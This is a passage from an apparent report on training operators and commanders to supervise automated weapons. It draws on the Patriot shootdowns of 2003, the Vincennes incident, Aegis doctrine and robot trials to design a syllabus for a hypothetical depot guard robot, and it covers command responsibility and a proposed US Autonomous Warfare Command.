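The survey experiments may also underestimate over-reliance. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while an operator often sees the label and the picture together. The experiments measured whether people followed wrong advice, but could not measure how often someone would overlook an intruder because no alarm had sounded, which could be the more common error on a long night shift.

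An organisation's practices also influence how far its operators rely on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automatic settings in the Patriot units that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. If the depot's procedures told the operator to fire whenever the software reported high confidence, he would be following orders when he accepted a wrong label, and adjusting his personal trust in the software would not correct the problem.

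None of these studies measured reliance in combat, so the guard commander shouldn't use 8.3% or 18.2% as an estimate for her own staff. She can repeat the experiment with them at the end of a night shift, using pictures from the depot's fence.

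## Training operators

In the guardroom test, Operator A accepted 15 of the 20 wrong labels, so the guard commander can't put him in charge of the gun until he has learned to check the labels. The best evidence on what he needs to learn comes from the Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The crews had passed their courses, but the courses had barely covered how the system could be wrong.

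*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes: semi-automatic, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and automatic, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

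### One minute to identify a Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it marked on their radar display as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

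The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent a coded friend-or-foe query to the aircraft and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew didn't know about it because the cockpit might not display such a failure.

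The Patriot crew had few other ways to check the aircraft's identity. All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could still have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had held fire a little longer, because its flight path was changing.

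The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Ministry of Defence describes the crew that shot down the Tornado jet as fully trained, but their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

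### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Units began putting their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so it could pick a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when Patriot falsely reported a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found one of the F/A-18s, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant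 Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire, and the official summary didn't explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

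Either way, the second report was weak confirmation. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Two batteries could therefore make the same mistake for the same reason. The depot has this problem whenever two of its robots look at the same wheel brace and both label it "possible weapon".

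An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had followed their training. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too fast for anyone to request permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to shoot down.

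### Why the drills failed

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

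In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles required a faster response. The Army was very pleased with the results, but Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that it was heading for trouble. The Army reduced crews' training and experience instead of preparing them for a harder job. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

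Supervising an automatic system was harder than authorising every launch, which keeps a crew busy and aware of what is in the sky. A supervising crew may have nothing to do for hours and then have to work out within a minute whether the software is wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described this as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

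Drills did not prepare Patriot crews for errors by the system. In a drill, the crew carries out a fixed procedure and the instructor scores whether they did the steps correctly, so crews could pass without ever having to decide that the system had made a mistake. Hawley reported in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army's board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" and remarked that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

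His team's two main recommendations in 2004 were to redesign the system so that operators, not the software, made the final decision to fire, and to reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. He used "expertise" rather than "training" because he meant the ability to think through an unfamiliar situation, which takes realistic practice, mentors and, above all, time.

The Army partly adopted the first. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which is designed to require an operator's consent for each engagement. Units had previously tried to get the same control by putting launchers on standby. The change still gave instructors more work, because crews had to learn new procedures.

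The second recommendation made less progress. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course for members of a working Patriot unit, built on *deliberate practice*, in which students repeatedly work on tasks just beyond their ability and get feedback from experts. He describes the results as positive but gives no figures, and he was assessing his own idea. Units could later buy the training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which he considered more important. Personnel rules were another obstacle, because reaching a basic professional level takes several years of full-time work and the Army usually moved people on before then.

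By 2017 the courses included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors showed trainees how to question the system's classifications. But the courses were not much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned the 2003 cases without getting much better at handling new ones.

Hawley is less confident in training than his recommendations might suggest. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are poor at staying alert when nothing happens. A good course could teach the depot operator to recognise a wrong label, but it couldn't keep him attentive at 04:00.

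### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy defends ships with a very similar system, Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use their systems. The systems can do much the same things, so the differences in use come largely from doctrine, staffing and training.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic setting | Fires unless a person stops it | Fires unless a person stops it |
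| Doctrine | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Prefers decisions by people |
| Identifying a target | Crews tended to accept the software's classification | Several qualified sailors work on it, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Teaching about faults | Trust the system | The friend-or-foe equipment may well be malfunctioning |

Requiring a person to approve each launch did not always prevent errors. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot missile system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Human approval gives little protection if the crew has learned to assume that the software is right.

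The Navy's approach has its own risks. The crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification. Navy training also doesn't necessarily make a crew slower to fire. A 1991 training manual advises sailors who get no friend-or-foe reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short, they must assume it is an enemy. A crew following that advice might also have fired on the Tornado, which sent no reply.

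In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on American F/A-18s in the Red Sea and shot one down. Investigators found that the data link for sharing aircraft positions had repeatedly dropped out before the engagement, and watchstanders described outdated friend-or-foe information and missing displays, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some of them systemic. Even a sceptical operator needs another source of information to check the machine against.

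The comparison also can't measure how much difference training makes, because ships and Patriot batteries have different crews, sensors and surroundings. A handful of accidents can't show which service's approach is safer. But the comparison does show that a service can choose how much its operators rely on a machine, and that it does so partly through its manuals.

### Did the developers cause the accidents?

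Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that accounts like these start too late. The armed forces often buy software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and operators try the software near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much, so operators have to live with faults they could have pointed out years earlier. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions come in the concept stage.

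Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

Ding therefore doubts that more experienced crews would have greatly reduced the risk in 2003. The faults in friend-or-foe identification left crews too little time and information to overrule the system. The British inquiry's findings on the Tornado allow a rough check of this claim. The last column is a judgement about what a better course might have changed, not a finding of the inquiry.

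| What went wrong | Who could have fixed it beforehand | What a better-trained crew could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The missile criteria were too broad | The Army and its contractor | Recognised that a descending jet could meet them, and watched the track for longer |
| The Tornado's transponder failed without a warning | The Royal Air Force and its suppliers | Treated silence as weak evidence of an enemy |
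| The simpler codes were missing | The battalion | Reported the gap before the shift |
| The communications equipment was in transit | Planners | Asked the neighbouring battery what it could see |
| The Tornado's route ignored the Patriot sites | Air planners | Nothing |

Ding is right about where most of the faults began. Training could have helped with several of them, but each remedy in the last column is less certain to work than fixing the fault itself. Watching for longer would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

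His argument is weaker for the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, the tactical director needed to know only that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it. An instructor could have taught that in an afternoon. But operators may forget their training under pressure, so a design that requires consent before firing is the better remedy.

The two explanations also overlap more than Ding implies. Hawley himself blames "irreversible" waterfall development and wants operators to try out prototypes. The Defense Science Board concluded that giving Patriot operators more control would require changes to software, displays and training. Ding repeats the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' course, though either step might have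 saved the Tornado.

Ding's remedy is to involve users from the start, but there is less evidence that this makes weapons safer. His supporting example is the US Air Force's flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was one mission and that a software failure would have had different consequences.

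The depot should send every fault found in the trials to both the engineer, who has to correct it, and the instructor, who has to teach operators about it until the engineer has corrected it.

### Marines who trained their own robot

One proposal for building operators' trust is to let them teach the robot themselves. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 40 US infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. One group played a computer game to learn what a ready-made ground robot could and couldn't do. The other used a game to "train" the robot's behaviour by repeating basic tasks.

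Each Marine then sent a real robot to inspect a box and clear a building while he did a counting task on a computer. The researchers recorded how often he looked at the robot's camera feed and took fewer looks as a sign of more trust. A hidden researcher was actually driving the robot, and for the second group he imitated how each Marine had played the game.

Marines who trained the robot spent significantly more time in the game than the other group, but the two groups' trust and counting-task scores were not clearly different. Bad weather ended the experiment early, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned a one-sided test for one of their measures, whether Marines chose the autonomous robot. With 20 Marines in each group, that test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 85%.

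The experiment did not compare Marines' trust with how often the robot was wrong, and a larger sample would not fix that. Because a person was controlling the robot, the experiment also could not show whether training a robot teaches people its real weaknesses. The depot could run a better version by letting operators correct the camera software's labels for a week, then testing whether they had become better at predicting its next mistakes.

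### Gunnery scores at Fort Carson

The soldiers who tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson in 2020 practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Brewer and colleagues report the results of four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, in seven live-fire engagements. The Army's standard is at least 70 points out of 100 per engagement.

Three crews reached that standard in at least six of the seven. The least experienced crew reached it in only three and scored zero in three others, because they were slow to find targets and fire. Differences this large suggest that practice matters, although four crews are too few to separate experience from ability or luck.

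The vehicles' speed was limited when they drove themselves, and operators rated the vehicles' autonomous capability at 1.4 out of 7 on average. Because the crews did so much by hand, a good gunnery score showed that they could hit targets with a robotic vehicle, but not that they could supervise one working by itself. Certifying a depot's operators on marksmanship would also leave their ability to supervise untested.

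The gunners also rated the self-driving function poorly, though they hadn't used it. The researchers suspect they picked up the opinion from the operators beside them. Instructors should let every crew member try each function, because otherwise one person's bad experience may determine the whole crew's opinion of it.

### A syllabus for the depot

The guard commander builds her course in four stages. The early ones give operators the knowledge they need for the later ones.

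Operators first learn how the system fails, starting with the faults found in the trials at the fence. For each fault, they learn when it occurs, what it looks like on the screen and what else they can check. The instructor then shows them new, unlabelled pictures and asks which ones the software will get wrong. This teaches them more than memorizing the software's accuracy would, because they learn to predict specific errors, such as mislabelling an umbrella at dusk.

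Operators also have to learn what every command does in every setting, because not knowing this was the danger in the F/A-18 case. If the self-defence override at the depot stays on until somebody switches it off, an operator who uses it during an attack and then forgets it removes the ten-second warning for the next person who climbs the fence. Trainees should learn this in the classroom, and the engineers should make the override switch off automatically.

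**Manual fallback.** Next, the instructor turns off the labels, then a camera, then the radio link to one robot. The operator must keep describing who is at the fence and send guards to any part of it he can't see. He needs regular practice because people who mostly monitor a machine lose the skill of doing the task themselves. Kahn and colleagues describe how the crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled their aircraft in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. Automation had made such emergencies rare, so pilots had less experience handling them.

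Operators at the depot need separate practice at switching over control, so that they always know which of them is driving the robot. In 2017, the captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* put its steering system into backup mode about an hour before the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors. According to Ding, that mode removed built-in safeguards and let several stations take over the steering, so the crew lost track of who controlled what.

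In the third stage, rehearsed disagreement, the operator practises overruling the software when it reports high confidence, time is short and other people agree with its assessment. The instructor might play the truck driver's approach with the label "possible weapon", have a second robot repeat the label, and ask a colleague to say over the radio that he sees a rifle. The operator has one minute to say what he can see for himself, find a source that doesn't depend on the same cameras, and decide whether he can safely wait.

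Some of these scenes must contain a real attacker. Otherwise operators will learn to always refuse, which would get a guard killed in a real attack. Hawley likewise warns that during a mass missile attack, a crew that distrusts the automation and insists on checking everything can be overwhelmed. The scenes should also change from course to course, since trainees will memorise a fixed set, as Patriot crews memorised their drills.

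To meet the pass mark, an operator has to reject 59 wrong labels in a row, which shows with 95% confidence that he accepts fewer than 5% of them. This is the same calculation as for the robots' trials. If he accepts one, he has to reject 92 others. With an equal number of correct labels and five minutes per scene, the shorter test takes about ten hours, or two days with breaks. The commander should set a separate limit on how many real attackers an operator may miss. Passing does not guarantee that an operator will do as well on a quiet night three months later.

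Operators should recertify after software updates, and each certificate should name the version the operator trained on. Boeing didn't explain the 737 Max's new anti-stall software well to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators reviewed those flights and a third that nearly crashed, and found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed.

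The depot can match retraining to what each update changes instead of repeating the whole course. Staff already run saved pictures through each new version, so the instructor can build a short lesson from the pictures whose labels have changed. A new font on the screen needs only a notice. If the update changes when the gun locks or which objects the software confuses, operators should repeat the relevant tests before their next shift. Tesla's 2023 software update, which was meant to keep drivers attentive, came with no test, only a written summary that they could ignore. Requiring operators to sign that they have read such a summary would be little better.

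The guardroom login already keeps the gun locked when nobody is logged in. Engineers can extend it to also keep the gun locked when the operator's certificate doesn't match the software version. If nobody on shift has the right certificate, the guards will have to defend the fence without the gun.

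## Training commanders

The gun's login checks the operator's certificate but not the guard commander's. The commander chose the robots' tasks and limits, decided how much they may do alone, and is responsible for the result, although she may never have operated one. During an incident, she learns what is at the fence mostly from the operator. She needs practice judging reports from people who are themselves interpreting a machine's output, a skill the operators' course doesn't cover.

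### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, whose system gave them wrong labels, the *Vincennes* crew had correct data. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's recordings with the crew's memories.

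| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What happened in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | The crew label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet | A crewman reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
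| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | Crewmen report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet | The ship fires |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

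The military code may have come from another aircraft. The crewman had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but his code reader kept covering the airport until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because most came from a man whose screen showed a steady climb. Fogarty suggests that the man misread the range as the altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack.

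Fogarty's timeline also provides some evidence for a third explanation, that the crew mistook another aircraft's speed for the airliner's. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131. At 06:52 an operator briefly called up the old number, which now belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred, but his reasoning rules out only a second aircraft numbered 4131, so confusion over 4474 remains possible.

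Nearly ten hours after the emergency, the ship's crew still wrongly reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the claim about the descent and wrongly placed the aircraft outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

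### Would the right altitude have stopped him?

Most of the reasons Rogers gave afterwards fitted an airliner just as well as a fighter. The aircraft came from an airfield that civilian and military flights shared. It was heading towards the ship, but the ship was about a mile from the centre of a civilian air route. The aircraft was not on the exact centre of that route but was well inside it. It had taken off 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable in the control room.

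The aircraft also did not answer the ship's warnings. UPI (1988) reported that American warships had sent four warnings on the emergency frequency for civilian aircraft, all addressed to an unidentified aircraft. The pilots may not have been listening or realised that the warnings were for them. The reports of a military code and a descent were the strongest signs of an attacking fighter, and both were wrong.

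Senior officers disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one fact was unlikely to have settled the matter. He argued that the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that an attacker can climb too. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe told reporters Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. The crew's starting assumption therefore mattered as much as the errors that followed.

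Some evidence from the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, goes against Crowe's view. Her captain judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, and some of his crew recognised it as a civilian flight. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system.

Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It recorded height, speed and codes, and people had to work out what these meant. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account, which suggests that the system had identified an airliner and the crew overrode it.

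### What the captain had decided earlier

The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* includes the summary of a 1992 thesis that examined the ship's organisation and circumstances, as well as stress, as possible causes. The inquiry provides plenty of support for looking beyond stress. Before the patrol, Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him. This left the air defence team under an officer who hadn't finished qualifying for the post, and a more junior man who thought him weak began to take the lead. The reports of a descent came from this junior man.

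The officer beside Rogers also had to brief headquarters by radio about the boats and the aircraft. He passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the screen in front of him, which showed it climbing. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that couldn't show altitude, and he habitually left the detailed readouts to others.

Asking a superior did not add a real check either. From his flagship in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less agreed to the engagement on condition that the *Vincennes* warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could judge only from the ship's reports.

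Accounts also differ on how the ship came to be in a gunfight under an air route. According to Fogarty, the Iranians fired first, at an American helicopter. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian waters, pursuing the gunboats, while the ship's own warnings described its position as international waters. If ADST is right, the decision to chase the boats helped create the shortage of time.

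Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist sent the officer beside Rogers a letter of censure for not checking the reports, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle. He is right about the captain, who had two fights to follow, but the officer beside him could have checked the altitude at a glance. Before a patrol, a captain can assign one person to do only that.

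The crew had trained mostly against attacks by missiles, aircraft and small boats, although one exercise in the Philippines required them to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. The ship had also sailed early and missed two exercises meant for the region. Fogarty wanted some target drones in future exercises to fly like airliners. Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Testing may help choose calmer operators, but it doesn't teach a commander to ask where a report came from.

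### Orders to a sergeant and orders to a robot

Armies prepare subordinates for surprises by telling them the purpose of an order. The US Army calls this *mission command*. According to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), its principles include commander's intent, mutual trust and "disciplined initiative". A sergeant who understands the intent may depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation.

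Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, argues that this method works only between people. In its doctrine, the British Ministry of Defence has been more optimistic. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, quotes the Ministry's definition, under which an autonomous system can understand "high-level intent and direction". He also cites NATO's view that truly autonomous complex systems did not yet exist. The depot's patrol robots don't meet the British definition, because they carry out the task as someone entered it.

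Suppose the guard commander writes this order for the night shift:

```
Follow anyone who comes through the north gap.
Be back at the gate before the 06:00 convoy.
```

A sergeant could act on it at once. An engineer would have to ask what almost every word means.

| Words in the order | What the sergeant understands | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow" | Keep him in sight without provoking him | A distance, a top speed and what to do if it loses him |
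| "anyone" | Not our own guards, and not a child fetching a ball | A way to recognise guards, and an instruction to alert the operator about children |
| "comes through" | Somebody entering, not leaving | A line on the map and a direction |
| "back at the gate" | Beside it, out of the trucks' way | An exact position |
| "before the 06:00 convoy" | Before the trucks arrive, even if they are early | A clock time, and a message if the convoy's time changes |
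| Both lines together | Use your judgement if they conflict | Which line comes first |

The last row matters most. At 05:50 a robot is following a man who is carrying a fuel can towards the ammunition store. If the engineer has given the second line priority, the robot leaves him and goes to the gate. The sergeant would stay with the man and radio that he will miss the convoy, because he knows the commander's intent is to keep the stores safe and the road open.

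The commander could add an exception for people near the store, but she won't think of every case. She should therefore tell the operator her intent as well as giving the robot its task, and let the operator extend, change or cancel the task without asking her. The robot also needs a way to hand the problem over to the operator. It could alert him five minutes before the two lines conflict, and keep following the man if the operator doesn't reply. That default is acceptable because the robot is unarmed, but an armed robot should lock its gun instead.

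Newer AI might infer from the word "convoy" that the robot should avoid the trucks, but the commander would still need to check what it had inferred. Officers do this with people through a *backbrief*, in which a subordinate explains the plan to the officer before starting. A robot could show its planned route and what it would do if the convoy came early or the radio failed. The commander could then correct a misunderstanding before the shift, but only in the cases she thought to ask about.

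### A course for the guard commander

The course begins with the robots' tested limits. War on the Rocks argues that combat leaders need to understand the basics of AI and how a system combines data into a recommendation. For the guard commander, the depot's own trial results are more useful than a general lecture. The instructor describes a situation, such as two people at the fence in fog, and she must predict what the software will get wrong and state how many trials support her prediction. If only 12 trials support it, she should recognize that this is too few to rely on. She also works several shifts at the operator's screen to learn how little it shows.

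The commander then practises setting and withdrawing the robot's authority. A warship's captain faces the same choice with Aegis, which can fire by itself or wait for permission. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator because it is peacetime. When the crew sound the alarm, they have less than five seconds to respond, and the missiles hit. Montgomery argues that the Navy trains its people to trust human judgement in peacetime and the machine in war, which leaves them badly prepared for confrontations in between.

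The story is fictional and doesn't show how often such attacks would happen, but it is a useful contrast to the *Vincennes*. A captain who always insisted on human approval would avoid some mistakes but would also lose some ships. In both cases, much depended on what the captain had arranged before anyone saw a target.

The guard commander can tie each permission to the conditions in which trials support it. A jammer, for example, may work under supervision in clear weather but need approval for each use in fog. She has to name in advance who may change the setting and on what evidence. In a training exercise, she withdraws a permission by radio, and the operator reads the new setting back from his screen. She shouldn't assume that an order has had its intended effect, because in 2003 an order meant only as preparation led to the launch of a Patriot missile.

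Next she works through the mission with the legal adviser, who needs the gun's error rates, its arc of fire and a count of who uses the road, as well as the card, to judge the gun. The most useful question is "Which fact, if it changed, would make this unlawful?" If the answer is "the road is closed", the operator must stop the gun when the road reopens, without waiting for another opinion. The adviser is unlikely to answer the phone within a minute at 02:14, and even if the adviser does, the decision belongs to the commander.

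The commander writes her rules for when to stop relying on the robots before the shift, while nobody is under pressure. Some rules depend on a simple event, such as a road reopening, a lost link or an operator no longer being able to check the labels himself. Others need a numerical threshold. If the software mislabels 1% of the 500 people who pass each day, she should expect about five false labels a day. If the errors are independent, 12 or more would happen by chance on only about one day in 180. After the twelfth false label in a day, she should suspect that something has changed and stop relying on the labels until somebody has found out what. Stopping has its own risks, so each rule also needs a plan for guarding the fence without the robots.

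The final exercise is modelled on the *Vincennes* incident. An operator the commander trusts reports that a man at the fence is raising a rifle, but the picture shows him walking away with an umbrella. She has 30 seconds to decide, about as long as Rogers had between the first report of a descent and his decision. To pass, she has to look at the picture or ask the operator what is in the man's hands and which way he is moving. For anything that changes over time, such as height or distance, she should ask for two readings, because one number can't show a trend. As in the operators' course, some of the reports must be true.

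The commander should take this test before and after the course. Krause found little research on trust between soldiers and autonomous systems, so the commander can't assume that the exercises work.

### What a commander must have known

*Command responsibility* is the legal rule that a commander can be guilty of crimes that her subordinates commit, even if she didn't order them. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if all of these are true:

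- Forces under her effective command or control committed the crime, and her failure to control them properly contributed to it.
- She knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances.
- She didn't do everything necessary and reasonable in her power to prevent it, punish it or report it.

The second condition is narrower in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The commander must have known, or had information that should have led her to conclude, that a crime was happening or about to happen. A commander who never asked for information may therefore be less likely to be held responsible under the Protocol than under the Rome Statute. The United States has joined neither treaty, though American law also holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes.

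The rule is hard to apply to robots because a robot can't commit a crime. If the gun fired by itself and killed a farm worker, no subordinate would have committed a crime for which the guard commander could be held responsible. A prosecutor would have to show that her own decision to use the gun was criminal, and an honest mistake usually isn't a war crime. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. The rule still covers the people who work with the robot. If the commander learned that an operator kept firing at men who had surrendered, and left him on shift, she could be liable for any further crimes he committed.

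Courts judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. In the inquiry, Fogarty and Crist similarly judged Rogers on what his crew had told him, although the correct altitude was on a screen within reach of his adviser.

Depot staff should record which test results the guard commander received and when, even though that record could later be evidence against her. Suppose the gun fires by itself in fog because the software mislabels an unarmed man. If the trial report warned about fog and she had received it, she will find it hard to argue that she couldn't have known. If nobody had tested the software in fog, the question is whether she should have asked. If 3,000 trials in fog had gone well, she has a strong defence.

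A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who approves a strike that AI has recommended. The author is concerned with decisions that take less than 90 seconds, under half the time Rogers had.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In the United States, the main new organisation is the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. He acknowledged that autonomous systems have "enormous implications" for doctrine and organisation as well as equipment, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set these deadlines:

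| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Sources differ on whether the last date depends on Congress. Vincent reports that creating the command needs a law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the new command's four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The Senate's draft defense bill would authorise a similar command with its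 own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests.

The plans describe careers in more detail than courses. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth's promise of "dedicated military career pathways" for officers and enlisted personnel. These could ease a problem Hawley found in the Patriot force, where people moved on before they had built up expertise. But officers who aren't robotics specialists will also command robots, and an infantry captain with two robots in her company may need the training more. The milestones Vincent reports include neither doctrine nor a course for commanders, though the full plan may cover both.

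A separate task force in Special Operations Command may do some of this work, since National Law Review describes its role as operational testing, training and deployment. The task force is absorbing the group for which the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion, but Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

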